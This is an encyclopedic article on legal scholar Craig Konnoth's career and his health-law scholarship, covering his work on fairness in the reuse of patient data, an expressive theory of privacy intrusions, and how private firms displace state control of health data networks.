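# Craig Konnoth: career and ideas in health law

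## Education, government practice and the move from Colorado to Virginia

Craig Konnoth is an American legal scholar who teaches at the University of Virginia School of Law. He works in health law, the body of rules on who may practice medicine, who pays for care and who may see a patient's records. Much of his writing is about how hospitals, insurers, researchers and software firms use patients' health data, and which government or company sets the terms. He also studies what he calls medical civil rights, which are civil rights claims that rely on the language of medicine. Before becoming an academic, he was a government lawyer in California, where he worked on Supreme Court cases about digital privacy and about conflicts between state and federal law, two subjects he later returned to in his scholarship.

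### Education and first work on LGBT rights

According to a CV from early 2021, Konnoth earned a B.A. from Fordham University in 2005, before turning to law, with majors in history and in mathematics and economics and a minor in computer science. As an undergraduate, he coauthored a clinical paper on the right dose of botulinum toxin for a painful condition of the buttock muscles. He then earned an M.Phil. in history at Cambridge in 2007, with a dissertation on John Milton and the secularization of British constitutional theory.

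Konnoth received his law degree from Yale in 2010. While there, he won the Parker Prize in Legal History for a 2009 *Yale Law Journal* article on gay rights litigation from the 1950s to the 1970s and the analogy between sexual orientation and race. He also supervised students in a group that worked on litigation for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) clients.

His first job after Yale, in 2010 and 2011, was a research fellowship at the Williams Institute, a center at UCLA's law school that studies law and policy on sexual orientation and gender identity. Much of the institute's work is empirical, and Konnoth and his colleagues estimated for legislators in Colorado, Delaware and Rhode Island how civil unions or same-sex marriage would affect their state budgets. He also drafted legislation on the rights of people with HIV and worked on Medicaid, the public insurance program for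 people with low incomes. Medicaid pays for a nursing home only after patients have used up most of their savings, but federal law lets a spouse who stays at home keep part of the couple's money. Same-sex couples had no such guarantee because the federal government did not then recognize their marriages. Konnoth and three co-authors wrote a 2012 report on extending the protection to them.

From 2011 to 2012, he was a law clerk to Judge M. Margaret McKeown of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Clerks research a judge's cases and help draft the opinions.

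### The California solicitor general's office

From 2012 to 2014 Konnoth was a deputy solicitor general in the California Department of Justice. A state's solicitor general handles its most important appeals and reports to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Deputies do much of the research and drafting. When UVA Law hired Konnoth, it said he had worked mainly on cases before the US Supreme Court, along with others in the California Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit.

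Much of this work involves keeping cases out of the Supreme Court. A party that loses in a lower court must petition the justices, who choose which appeals to hear. If California won in the lower court, its lawyers file a brief in opposition, arguing that the Court should leave the ruling alone. Konnoth worked on such briefs defending California's ban on foie gras from force-fed birds and its rule that opticians may not sell prescription glasses where eye examinations take place. The Court declined to hear either case. He also worked on a brief in opposition in *Pickup v. Brown*, which concerned therapy that aims to change a minor's sexual orientation.

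*Riley v. California* (2014) reached a full hearing. In 2009 San Diego police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, found two handguns under the hood of his car and arrested him. An officer took a smartphone from his pocket. About two hours later a detective searched it for signs of gang activity and found photographs of Riley in front of a car that the police suspected had been involved in a recent shooting. A jury convicted Riley over the shooting, and he was sentenced to 15 years to life. He appealed, arguing that the police had needed a warrant to search the phone.

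California relied on an established exception to the warrant requirement that lets police search people they arrest and the things those people are carrying. In 1973 the Supreme Court had applied that exception to a cigarette packet without asking whether the officer had a particular reason to look inside. The State's lawyers argued that a phone was like any other object in a pocket. They added that evidence could be lost while officers waited for a warrant, because an accomplice might wipe the phone remotely or encryption might lock it. At the hearing the State also offered a narrower rule, under which officers could look at anything on the phone that they could once have found on paper, such as a photograph in a wallet.

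All nine justices ruled against the State. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that the exception exists to protect officers and to stop an arrested person from destroying evidence, and that the data on a phone cannot injure anyone. To prevent remote wiping, police can switch the phone off or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals. Roberts gave great weight to the quantity and variety of what a phone contains, citing web searches for the symptoms of a disease as one example. After *Riley*, police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, but they may still search it without one in an emergency.

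Konnoth was one of several lawyers on the State's brief. Because the brief set out a client's position, it is poor evidence of what any of them thought about phone searches. Konnoth's own articles on privacy began to appear only after he left the office.

States also take part in cases to which they are not parties by filing written arguments called amicus briefs. Konnoth lists himself as a primary co-drafter of two that California filed with other states. One was in the *Hobby Lobby* case, about employers with religious objections to covering contraception in their health plans. The other was in *Northwest v. Ginsberg*, where the central issue was preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

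The dispute in *Northwest* began in 2008, when Northwest Airlines ended Rabbi S. Binyomin Ginsberg's membership in its frequent flyer program. The airline said that he had abused the program by complaining too often, and the program's terms let it decide this in its "sole judgment." Ginsberg sued under a rule of Minnesota law that requires each party to a contract to treat the other fairly and in good faith. Northwest argued that his claim was barred by the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which prohibits states from enforcing any law "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline.

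In April 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Northwest. The Court had held earlier that passengers may sue an airline for breaking its own promises, because the airline took on those duties voluntarily. Minnesota, however, did not allow the parties to a contract to opt out of the duty of good faith, so the justices treated it as a state-imposed duty that the federal statute preempted. States have a stake in such cases because a broad reading of one federal statute can displace a whole group of state rules. Konnoth was also counsel on California's amicus brief in *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), which raised the same problem over the city port's rules for trucks. He later studied preemption in his own research, in *Preemption through Privatization* (Konnoth, 2020).

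### Fellowships and work for the federal health department

Konnoth moved into teaching in 2014 as a Sharswood Fellow and lecturer at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. He stayed until 2017, and in his last year he also held the Rudin Fellowship in the medical ethics division of NYU Langone Medical Center. Such fellowships give practicing lawyers time to publish before they apply for permanent posts. Konnoth taught health law, LGBT health law and bioethics, and health information law.

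That last subject starts with the electronic health record, a health care provider's digital file on a patient. Such a record can hold far more than diagnoses. Konnoth's 2021 article *Health Data Federalism* lists blood pressure and heart rate, past illnesses, medications, allergies, sexual and reproductive history, genetic and family history, and insurance coverage. Insurers and the companies that supply the record software can also see the data.

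The main federal privacy rules for these records come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Congress left most of the detail to the US Department of Health and Human Services, which wrote the rules. They bind most health care providers, health insurers, and the contractors that handle records for them. A hospital may share a record without asking the patient for treatment, payment or the running of the hospital. For most other purposes, it needs either the patient's written permission or a specific exception in the rules. A company that sells fitness trackers directly to consumers usually falls outside HIPAA, even if it collects the same heart-rate data as a hospital.

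Konnoth took part in debates about these rules while he was still a fellow. Federal law has long protected the records of addiction treatment more strictly than other medical records, and in 2016 he submitted a comment to the health department in favor of aligning the two sets of rules. Congress brought them much closer together in 2020. Also in 2016, after the mass shooting at a gay nightclub in Orlando, he and the bioethicist Arthur Caplan published a short article on the distress that confusion over HIPAA caused there.

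Konnoth then worked with the department itself on health data regulation in early 2017, as he disclosed in the first footnote of *Health Data Federalism*. He did so under an October 2016 agreement based on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows federal agencies to borrow staff temporarily from universities and from state and local governments. In December 2016, Congress had passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which called for new federal rules to make health data move more easily between providers. Konnoth does not describe his tasks, so whether he had any part in those rules is unknown. He states that the article uses no information from the job. The job gave him some inside experience of the department, whose policies he criticizes in his later work.

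### Colorado, 2017 to 2021

In 2017 Konnoth became an associate professor at the University of Colorado Law School, where he taught health law, property law, and sexuality and the law. He also directed the school's health law certificate program. Dayna Bowen Matthew, a scholar of health and race, had founded the program before she left Colorado to teach at Virginia, where Konnoth later moved as well.

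Konnoth also pursued his work on data at Silicon Flatirons, a center for technology law and policy at the University of Colorado founded by Phil Weiser, later the state's attorney general. In April 2019 he helped organize a conference there with the law firm Polsinelli. The program, in Silicon Flatirons' *Supporting Data-Driven Health Care Innovation* (2019), covered the legal problems that arise when medical care depends on data moving through networks. The organizers asked what standard doctors must meet when treating patients remotely and how insurers should pay for that care. They also raised the risk that networked medical devices could be hacked and the light regulation of wearable devices and health apps.

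Most of the panelists were investors, hospital executives and practicing lawyers. Konnoth moderated the panel on policy for health data and data networks. One panelist was Lucia Savage, chief privacy and regulatory officer of the digital health company Omada Health. He later thanked her in *Health Data Federalism*.

Konnoth was the first faculty director of the center's Health Data and Technology Initiative, in 2020 and 2021. He organized an online conference in April 2020 on health information technology and the Cures Act, and a panel that September on electronic health records in the COVID-19 pandemic. Artificial intelligence was only a minor part of his activities in these years. In November 2019 he spoke about its use in health care at a conference at United Arab Emirates University.

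Early in Konnoth's time in Colorado, his article "Health Information Equity" won a Privacy Papers for Policy Makers Award in 2018, and he presented it that February at the US Senate. He also continued his litigation work, filing amicus briefs in LGBT rights cases in the Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for Colorado. In 2020 he edited an online symposium on race and health for the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's center for health law and bioethics.

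### The University of Virginia

In January 2020, before the law school at Virginia hired him, Konnoth spoke on LGBT health at a conference there about civil rights as a public health question. His appointment as a full professor was due to begin on July 1, 2021.

UVA Law gave its reasons for hiring Konnoth in its announcement. The dean, Risa Goluboff, called his work on health equity "more important now than ever" and credited him with changing how people think about the relationship between law and medicine. Margaret Foster Riley, who directs the school's health law program, pointed to the range of his work across health law, bioethics and privacy, and to the health disparities that the pandemic had made more visible. Both professors emphasized health equity and civil rights, while data regulation, the subject of about half his publications, came up only in Riley's brief mention of privacy.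 This emphasis is more informative than the praise, which is standard in such announcements.

In the same year, the Greenwall Foundation, which funds bioethics research, chose Konnoth for its Faculty Scholars Program, a three-year award for early-career researchers. According to UVA Law's *Professor Named Greenwall Faculty Scholar*, the program had chosen just over 60 scholars from 40 institutions since 2002. His project, "Bioethics in Movement Advocacy," was about activists who put their claims in medical terms, for example by describing racism as a virus. The Greenwall Foundation's *Craig Konnoth, JD, MPhil* lists the questions he proposed to study, including when such an argument counts as bioethics and what ethical concerns the technique raises. Konnoth traced the idea to his own advocacy, where he had noticed how often movements draw on traditions outside the law.

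Konnoth was elected Martha Lubin Karsh and Bruce A. Karsh Bicentennial Professor of Law on August 25, 2022, according to the University of Virginia's *List of faculty holding bicentennial professorships to date* (2025). The Karsh chairs support scholars whose work bears on democracy and the rule of law. UVA Law said when it filled the first of them that they rotate every three years, so his term would ordinarily have ended in August 2025. The school may not follow that schedule strictly, because the 2025 list also includes Michael Gilbert, who received a Karsh chair in 2019.

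UVA Law's *About the Program* lists a course that overlaps with Konnoth's research, Medicalization and the Law, in both 2021–22 and 2022–23, his first two years on the faculty. It does not name the teacher. In May 2024 he appeared on the school's podcast, *Common Law*, with Karen Tani of the University of Pennsylvania. They discussed why advocates now so often use the language of medicine and disability to talk about poverty and racial discrimination.

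## Fairness and privacy in the use of patients' data

Hospitals and insurers collect health information to treat patients and to pay for their care. Researchers often reuse it, for example to find out which patients a drug harms. This reuse, called secondary research, carries risks for the patients, and Konnoth asked who should bear them in his award-winning article *Health Information Equity* (2017). The article appeared in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, whose print issue used the title of an earlier draft, *Governing Health Information*. In the draft, he based his case on a comparison with income tax. The published abstract does not mention tax and appeals to reciprocity and fair play.

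### Who bears the risk

The argument starts from the amount of data that secondary research needs. In a clinical trial, researchers recruit a limited group of patients and test a hypothesis they chose in advance. In secondary research they search the records of ordinary care, and with enough records they can find links that nobody had thought to test. Konnoth's draft cites Sentinel, a Food and Drug Administration program that looks for dangers in drugs already on sale. By mid-2014 it could reach the prescription records of nearly 180 million Americans, although that count included some people twice because they had changed insurance plans. Policymakers wanted to go further and build a "learning health system", in which the result of every treatment enters a database and patterns in the database guide the doctor who treats the next patient.

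Konnoth then argues that federal law makes the records of some people, mainly those on Medicaid and Medicare, much easier to collect than the records of others. Medicare is the federal insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for both programs, has paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and a federal statute makes the agency's data available for research. A summary of the article, The Regulatory Review's *The Problem of Health Information Inequity* (2019), reports that CMS had given researchers more than 2,100 datasets on publicly insured patients, a more than hundredfold increase since 2009.

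Some people can keep their data out of research databases more easily than others. Patients who can afford to pay a doctor directly can ask the doctor to withhold their data. Under a 2016 Supreme Court ruling, states cannot demand data from health plans that employers fund themselves. Healthy people also have fewer medical records because they see doctors less often, and the readings from their fitness trackers or workplace checkups may never reach a research database.

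As a result, Konnoth says, poor, sick and elderly people carry more of the burdens. Some of these concern security. A stolen record can lead to identity theft or insurance fraud, and fear of exposure keeps some people away from doctors. Konnoth cites a figure of more than half a million Americans who did not seek early cancer treatment because they worried about privacy. Others concern autonomy, a person's control over their own information. In UVA Law's version of the abstract, Konnoth notes that patients may find a research project morally or religiously repugnant, and that using their data without consent seems to injure their dignity even with their names removed.

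The evidence for unequal harm is weaker than the evidence for unequal collection. The Regulatory Review repeats two of Konnoth's statistics on security: breaches exposed 113 million electronic health records in 2015, and almost 90 percent of health care organizations admitted to a breach between 2014 and 2016. Both figures cover the health system as a whole, so they do not show that publicly insured patients suffer more breaches or that research access causes them. Konnoth infers that people face more chances of a breach when more researchers hold and query their records, which is plausible, but he gives no measured difference.

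Suppose, for example, that patients in public programs make up 35 percent of a population but supply 70 percent of the records that researchers use, and that every record carries the same risk. In a population of 100 people with 100 records, the 35 public patients would supply 70 records, or two each, and the other 65 people would supply 30, or about 0.46 each. The average public patient would therefore bear about 4.3 times the risk of the average person outside those programs.

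The last premise is that such a ratio is unfair. In the draft, Konnoth bases this on two principles of tax policy. Horizontal equity requires the state to treat equally well-off people alike, and vertical equity requires it to ask more of people who are better off. Konnoth applies both to privacy risk, and measures how well off people are by income, age, health and family size. On this view, even a ratio of one to one would be too high in the example, because public patients are worse off on average and should bear less than an equal share of the risk.

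Konnoth anticipates the objection that people should get out of the system what they put in, and that a healthy person gains little by serving as a comparison for the sick. He replies that the present arrangement fails this test too, since a rich patient who keeps their records private still benefits from treatments that researchers developed with the records of poorer patients. This is his best argument because it relies only on the ordinary objection to free riding and requires no theory of redistribution. The published abstract relies on the same intuition when it refers to reciprocity and fair play.

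The draft takes no position on whether anyone should collect the data. Konnoth regards the long argument between defenders of privacy and defenders of research as more or less over, since the benefits of research are so large that collection will go ahead. He argues that if it does, the risks should be shared fairly. A reader who rejects mass collection altogether can accept everything he writes about sharing the risks and still object to his remedies, most of which would bring more people into the system.

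### The three remedies

Konnoth first proposes collecting data on more patients. In the draft, he suggests that every provider should report on every patient, including those who pay their own bills, and that the federal government could require states to make this a condition of a medical license. The published article, as The Regulatory Review describes it, relies more on the powers of CMS. About 90 percent of primary care providers accept Medicare or Medicaid, so the agency could require them to also report data on their privately insured patients and penalize them if they refused. States could offer tax deductions for checkups that generate data, and employers could offer gift cards or cheaper insurance.

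If everyone outside the public programs in the invented example also supplied two records, the pool would grow from 100 records to 200 and the ratio would fall from 4.3 to 1.0. A study that picked 40 records at random would take about 14 from public patients instead of 28. But the public patients' 70 records would still be in storage, where a thief could take them as before. Wider collection makes the burden more equal mainly by adding to the burden on other people. Konnoth concedes that poor and elderly patients would remain vulnerable.

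His second remedy concerns which records researchers select from the pool. A study usually needs only a certain number of patients to reach a reliable result, and each time someone queries or transmits a record, they create another chance of a breach or of someone working out whose record it is. Konnoth therefore suggests in the draft that researchers draw mainly on the records of people with higher incomes, provided they are reasonably sure that the condition they are studying looks the same at every income level. He also suggests that people whose records have been used in several studies should at some point be exempt from more. Unlike wider collection, this remedy could directly reduce the risk to disadvantaged patients.

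The third remedy is a body to coordinate the other two, created under existing law if possible. In the draft, Konnoth criticizes the federal data programs for hardly consulting one another and recommends putting Sentinel and two large research networks under one entity. The second remedy could hardly work without such a body, because no program can tell how many times the others have used a patient's record.

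These proposals have a practical difficulty that Konnoth does not resolve in the draft. Membership in a public program is a crude sign of hardship, since Medicare covers wealthy retirees as well as poor ones. To adjust privacy risk to a patient's real circumstances, the coordinating body would need to link the patient's income, family size and state of health to the medical record, so protecting poor patients' privacy would require learning more about them.

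In the draft, Konnoth also makes a more radical proposal about consent. Researchers who want identifiable records have traditionally asked each patient for permission. He would replace this with what he calls democratic consent, in which voters elect representatives who set rules for collection that bind everyone, as tax law does. Courts would guard against abuse. He points to Iceland, where the supreme court struck down a public-private project to gather detailed information on every citizen. Konnoth takes the case as evidence that judicial limits can work, though others treat it as a warning about letting a majority decide such matters.

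### Too much data or too little

Research ethicists have mostly worried about studies that leave disadvantaged people out, because the resulting treatments may suit them badly. Konnoth acknowledges this problem, which he calls underinclusion, but criticizes the field for paying much less attention to overinclusion, in which the same people supply too much of the data and bear too much of the risk.

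AI has made underinclusion more pressing. Many hospitals now use clinical decision support software, which compares a patient with many earlier patients and suggests a diagnosis or treatment. Its advice depends on whose records the developers used to train it. In *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*, the health law scholar Barbara Evans (2023) argues that privacy rules can skew the training data. If the law lets each patient refuse, and those who refuse differ from those who agree, the software is trained on an unrepresentative group. Evans writes that consent rules have an "ominous potential to bias AI training data" and so to make health care less equal.

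Evans also argues that refusing consent protects people less than they suppose, because when enough similar patients agree to a study, the software can infer facts about the person who refused. The demand for consent in this kind of research is relatively new. In 1977 a federal commission found that medical researchers still routinely used patients' records without asking. Evans prefers an older approach that places strict duties of care on whoever holds the data, much like the duties a doctor owes a patient. In another 2023 article, Evans observed that critics fault HIPAA's privacy rule both for allowing too much access to health information and for allowing too little.

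Konnoth and Evans disagree less than this suggests. Both want to rely less on individual consent, and both care about how the system treats disadvantaged groups. Konnoth's draft had listed some of Evans's earlier work among studies of who should control data that left out distributive justice, but by 2023 distributive justice was central to Evans's argument. Wider data collection should suit both, because it would include the well-off patients who now escape it, as Konnoth wants, and leave fewer of the gaps that worry Evans.

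The conflict comes with Konnoth's second remedy, which favors using richer patients' records in order to spare poorer patients. Software trained mainly on richer patients' records could work worse for the poor. Konnoth tries to prevent this by limiting the remedy to conditions that income does not affect, but researchers can learn which conditions those are only by first studying enough poor patients. The proposal also assumes that a study can stop once it has enough records. Evans describes medical AI as needing ever more data, and more varied data, which leaves less room to leave anyone's records out.

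Konnoth wrote before this debate over medical AI took its present form, but parts of the draft suggest how he might respond. He notes that members of minority groups are less likely to provide their information, and that the resulting gaps bias research. He accepts that spreading the benefits of research fairly may require collecting more data from marginalized people, even though this would add to their privacy burdens. He also wants the benefits to reach them, and in the UVA Law abstract he calls for the doctors who treat worse-off patients to have decision support software and devices that learn from data. So he could consistently support gathering more records from a disadvantaged group to build a tool that serves that group. He gives no rule for how much extra risk a given benefit would justify, and leaves that to democratic debate, in which the people concerned often have little influence.

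*Balancing Bias Mitigation and Data Protection in AI-Driven Healthcare* (Doğan, 2025) examines a similar problem under the European Union's AI Act, its general data protection law and its planned system for sharing health data.

Konnoth has since written about AI directly. His chapter "AI and data protection law in health" appears in Barry Solaiman and I. Glenn Cohen's *Research handbook on health, AI and the law* (2024), an international survey. The preceding chapter, "Algorithmic discrimination and health equity," by Jessica Roberts and Peter Salib, is closer to the dispute over biased data.

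### Privacy intrusions and social status

In his draft's list of the harms of data collection, Konnoth cites his article *An Expressive Theory of Privacy Intrusions* (2017), where he argues that a government intrusion can do harm even if officials never use the information or show it to anyone. Most accounts of privacy miss this harm. They usually focus on the damage done after someone obtains the information, as when an employer learns of a diagnosis and rejects an applicant, or a thief opens a bank account in a patient's name.

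Konnoth draws on expressive theories of law, which deal with what people understand an official act to mean. In UVA Law's version of the abstract, he compares state searches to a nativity scene in a public square and to the segregation of minorities. He believes that in each case people draw conclusions about whom the state respects. In his view, the person searched feels insulted, and onlookers may come to think less of everyone in the same group.

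Konnoth uses school drug tests as one example. When a school tests its athletes, it shows that it abhors drug abuse, a purpose the Supreme Court has recognized. Observers may also conclude that students are too immature to make good choices. He argues that intrusions in other settings can suggest that women who seek abortions are ignorant, that prisoners and people on parole are morally inferior, or that people with certain diseases are dangerous. Intrusions also raise the standing of those who carry them out, such as teachers, police officers and prison wardens, by showing whom society trusts to search others.

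LaToya Baldwin Clark, who reviewed the article for the legal website Jotwell in 2019, highlighted Konnoth's argument that officials' searches can lower a group's status, as well as being more common among people whose status is already low. She applied the idea to Facebook, which had recently given other companies access to its users' data, and concluded that a company can disrespect its users in this way but cannot assign social status as the government can. That limits how far the theory applies to health data, much of which private insurers and software firms hold.

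Konnoth applies the theory to lawsuits over mass surveillance. Plaintiffs in federal court must have standing, which means they must have suffered a real injury of their own. Government lawyers have objected that people whose data was merely collected cannot show that anyone misused it. Konnoth answers that the loss of status should count as the injury. This is harder to argue when the state watches everyone, because no group then ranks below another. He responds that mass surveillance lowers the status of citizens as a whole in relation to their government.

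Konnoth's remedies for a government intrusion include stopping it or apologizing for it but also, more surprisingly, making it routine or keeping it secret. A search that everyone undergoes singles nobody out, and people cannot take offense at a search they never learn about. Baldwin Clark ended her review by wondering whether, if Konnoth is right, more breaches might not be "such a bad thing." Breaches would still harm anyone whose identity was stolen, since routine and secrecy address only the insult. Secrecy also takes away the victim's chance to object.

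The idea of routine intrusion, however, gives Konnoth another reason to support collecting patients' data more widely. When researchers mainly use Medicaid records, poor patients may reasonably conclude that the state values their privacy less than other people's. If the state collected everyone's records on the same terms, they would have less reason to think so, though the records could still be stolen.

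## Who controls health data: states, the federal government and private firms

Collecting everyone's records on the same terms requires someone with the power to set them. In *Privatization's Preemptive Effects*, Konnoth (2021) argued that this power was passing from the states to private firms, with the federal government's help, in health care, education and several other fields. The *Harvard Law Review* published the article in April 2021, a year after Konnoth first posted a draft.

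In ordinary preemption, state law gives way to federal law. Konnoth is interested in cases where it gives way to something a firm has decided, and he describes three ways this can happen:

- **Preempt and delegate.** Federal law removes a state rule without replacing it, so private contracts fill the gap. For example, a company that funds its own employees' health plan escapes state insurance law, and the plan's terms decide what the employees receive.
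- **Incented preemption.** The state's law survives, but federal incentives help private competitors undercut a state program. Konnoth's example is the Trump administration's attempt to subsidize private religious schools.
- **Delegated preemption.** The federal government lets a firm decide which state rules will apply to its own industry. A 2018 plan for a national health data network is the main example.

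Konnoth considers each of these more dangerous than the one before. "Preemption" is a loose word for the second, since a state program that loses its customers to a subsidized rival keeps its legal authority. In *Health Data Federalism*, published later in 2021, Konnoth often uses the more accurate "displacement" instead.

Konnoth says he is the first to fully combine research on privatization with research on preemption. Several scholars were evidently working on the problem at the same time. Rubenstein (2020) made a similar claim in *Supremacy, Inc*, saying he had opened "a new area of study" where federalism meets federal outsourcing. Konnoth's draft was online by April 2020, and Rubenstein's article, which cites a court ruling from that October, appeared in print before Konnoth's final version. Elengold and Glater (2021) then published a study of student loan companies that try to share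 the federal government's protection from state law.

However, Konnoth's theory is broader than Rubenstein's. Rubenstein writes about federal contractors, such as private immigration prisons, and wants the Supreme Court to overrule the precedents that let their contracts displace state law. Konnoth also covers firms without federal contracts, and he would keep private firms involved but give states more power over them. His claim to be first is strongest for this combination.

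Health data is the only field Konnoth knows of in which all three kinds of displacement appear. A hypothetical patient can show how they work. She lives in Vermont, has health insurance through her employer and once saw a heart specialist at a hospital in New York. While visiting Maine, she needs a doctor.

### Her insurance claims

After each visit, the hospital sends the patient's health plan a claim listing the diagnosis and treatment. States began to collect such data in the 1980s, when health costs were rising fast. In 1983, Iowa created a commission that could demand data from hospitals, insurers and the state's Medicaid program. By 2016, between 20 and 30 states had built or begun to build all-payer claims databases, which gather claims from public and private insurers. States use them to compare prices and treatments and to study problems such as opioid use.

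Whether Vermont can demand this patient's claims depends on how her employer pays for her care. If the employer buys a policy from an insurance company, the state can require the insurer to report the claims. Many large employers instead pay the medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Liberty Mutual did this for its own employees and used Blue Cross Blue Shield as the processor. When Vermont ordered Blue Cross to hand over the data, Liberty Mutual told it not to comply.

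The Supreme Court sided with Liberty Mutual in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016). ERISA, a 1974 federal law, already requires employee benefit plans to report certain information to the Department of Labor. The Court held that reporting was central to the federal system, and that separate reporting rules from many states would burden plans meant to work the same way nationwide.

The ruling left a large gap in the databases. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in dissent that about a third of people with insurance were in self-funded plans. In 2018 such plans covered 83 percent of employees at businesses with at least 1,000 workers, but only 14 percent at those with fewer than 100. Without claims from these plans, Medicaid and Medicare patients make up a larger share of the data, which adds to the unequal burden that Konnoth had criticized in 2017. This skew can also mislead researchers. In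 one case, Medicaid data suggested that a drug was harmful, but a less skewed dataset showed that the finding was wrong.

Konnoth argues that *Gobeille*, which most commentators treat as ordinary preemption, really gave power to private contracts, because ERISA does not specify how a plan should share claims data with a state. Liberty Mutual's agreements with its employees and with Blue Cross did, and they prevailed after the ruling. Konnoth describes the result fairly, but the Court never ruled on Liberty Mutual's argument about its contracts. In an earlier case, it had refused to let insurers escape state law simply by writing a contrary term into a plan. A clearer example of contracts prevailing came in 2017, when the Court upheld a statute under which contracts for federal employees' health insurance override state law.

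*Gobeille* also does not fit well with the claim that the federal government was using companies as "stand-ins." The decision did shift power to private firms, but the Obama administration had supported Vermont and warned that a ruling for the company could let plans avoid state law by adding a clause.

### The route from New York to Maine

The doctor in Maine needs the patient's medical record, which contains much more than her claims. To send it, the two hospitals need a common data format and a network that connects them. States worked on both in the 1990s. Ohio, for example, passed a law in 1994 that required electronic claims for public health programs. Other states built exchanges that let hospitals, laboratories and insurers send records to one another.

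At first the federal government mostly helped states. Congress set aside $2 billion in 2009 for health information technology, of which $564 million went directly to states for their exchanges. From 2016, states could also recover 90 percent of the cost of connecting Medicaid providers to these exchanges, under a program due to end in 2021.

As the early grants ran out, the state exchanges had to compete with networks run by the companies that sell electronic health record software. The largest of these companies, Epic, already had information on nearly 40 percent of the US population in its network. Konnoth counts the loss of the subsidies as displacement because it shifted the advantage from states to firms. He admits that others might see the subsidies as a temporary favor to the states, a view that makes their end look less like a transfer of power.

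The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 called for a common agreement among health data networks across the country. In January 2018 the health department published a draft, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement, or TEFCA. Under the plan, hospitals and smaller exchanges connect through a limited number of large "qualified" networks, and a private organization coordinates the system. The department gave that job to The Sequoia Project, an industry alliance, in 2019. By Konnoth's count, about seven of the alliance's 63 members in 2021 were state bodies. Colorado told the department that it could not afford the proposed structure.

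The evidence that federal policy weakened state exchanges is limited. Konnoth relies on a 2014 survey, which found that the number of planned exchanges had fallen by 60 percent in two years and the number in operation by 11 percent. Only half of those in operation said they were financially viable. These figures suggest that exchanges struggled to pay for themselves, but the survey predates TEFCA, so it cannot show how TEFCA affected the states.

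The national network began operating in December 2023. Epic ran one of the first five qualified networks, and state governments ran none. The patient's record could therefore travel from New York to Maine through a network owned by the hospital's software vendor, much as Konnoth had expected.

### Whose privacy rules apply

States also passed the first medical privacy laws. The HIPAA privacy rules, which took effect in 2003, set a minimum and left stricter state laws in force, so protections vary by state. Texas, for instance, restricts the sale of medical data even in some cases where HIPAA would allow it with the patient's authorization.

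For the patient in Maine, the important difference is consent. Maine lets a record enter an exchange unless the patient opts out, while New York requires the patient to opt in. An exchange that follows Maine's rules may therefore lack the consent needed to get her record from New York. The American Hospital Association warned that hospitals might be unable to tell whether they could lawfully answer a request from another state.

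Konnoth considers three solutions. The network could follow each state's law, adopt a policy that satisfies every state, or write its own policy and override the states. He thinks the first would defeat the purpose of a national network and calls the second impossible. He may dismiss the second too quickly. Asking every patient for consent would seem to satisfy both Maine and New York, though it would slow exchange in Maine. Konnoth expects the third to prevail, and thinks the courts would probably let federal policy displace at least some state privacy laws.

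The 2018 draft required networks to follow state privacy law but let the private coordinator update the agreement. Konnoth infers that the coordinator could have used this power to remove the protection for state law. Some firms wanted it removed. Epic, for example, called the requirement to obey applicable laws "extraneous" and asked the department to delete it.

After many objections, the department's second draft, in 2019, reserved the final say over updates for its own health technology office. Delegated preemption, which Konnoth considered the most dangerous of the three routes, therefore remained a proposal. He still expected the coordinator to make most of the decisions in practice, citing research by the legal scholar Emily Hammond, who found that federal agencies rarely reject rules written by the private bodies they oversee. Her finding is a good reason to watch the arrangement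 closely, but Konnoth had no example from the health network.

### What could go wrong

Konnoth objects to private control mainly because firms profit by withholding data when sharing would help patients and by selling it when privacy should come first. A software company can keep customers by making it hard to send records to a rival's system. Congress banned this practice, known as information blocking, in the Cures Act, and the health department issued detailed rules in 2020. Konnoth doubted that the department would enforce them well, since a company can obstruct data exchange by giving it low priority. Private networks also have little reason to serve rural areas where they expect no profit.

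Konnoth suspects that Liberty Mutual wanted to keep its claims data for commercial reasons, although the company told the Supreme Court it was concerned about privacy and costs. Part of his evidence is a line in its original complaint, which refers to designing its plan "to meet its own competitive needs." That line describes the whole plan, so it is little evidence of why the company withheld data. A separate investigation by New York's attorney general better supports the general worry about insurers' commercial motives. It found that insurers had manipulated the data they pooled to set payment rates, and had underpaid New Yorkers by up to 20 percent.

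Private control also makes mistakes harder to discover and correct. Federal contractors generally do not have to answer freedom of information requests or follow the rulemaking procedures that bind agencies. Replacing the operator of a national network would be expensive and disruptive, so even an operator that performs badly might keep its contract.

Konnoth thinks states are harder for any one company to control, because hospitals, doctors and insurers all lobby them and often disagree. But the same groups lobby the federal government, so this cannot fully explain why states would do better. His stronger point is that some states will usually be led by the party out of power in Washington, which has a reason to act when federal officials do not.

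### Giving states a larger role

Konnoth does not want to exclude private firms, because they have much of the technical expertise and sometimes resist government overreach. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Apple and Google refused officials' requests for more intrusive tracking than the companies had proposed. He thinks privatization can work well when the government can define the task and judge the results, when firms compete for the contract, and when their interests match the public's. But he says a national health data network involves little competition, and the firms' interests are poorly matched with the public's.

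He also accepts much of the case for national uniformity. States disagree even about who counts as a resident for reporting purposes, and a network of health records works only if its parts can connect. He would therefore keep the federal government in charge of common standards.

The first remedy would give states the first option to run the systems, as the Affordable Care Act did with its insurance marketplaces. This works best for claims data. Justice Stephen Breyer suggested in *Gobeille* that the Department of Labor could authorize states to collect data from self-funded plans on its behalf. With one national format, Vermont could receive the patient's claims without imposing its own rules on her employer. In 2016 the department asked for comments on collecting such data, but it took no further action under the Trump administration.

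For medical records, Konnoth would let states, alone or in groups, run the qualified networks within a national framework. He suggests that they could then adjust their own privacy laws to permit exchange. But networks in New York and Maine would still follow different rules on patient consent, so someone would have to set a rule for records that cross state lines. States would also need money, because the first option to run a network is of little use to a state that could not keep its previous exchange going.

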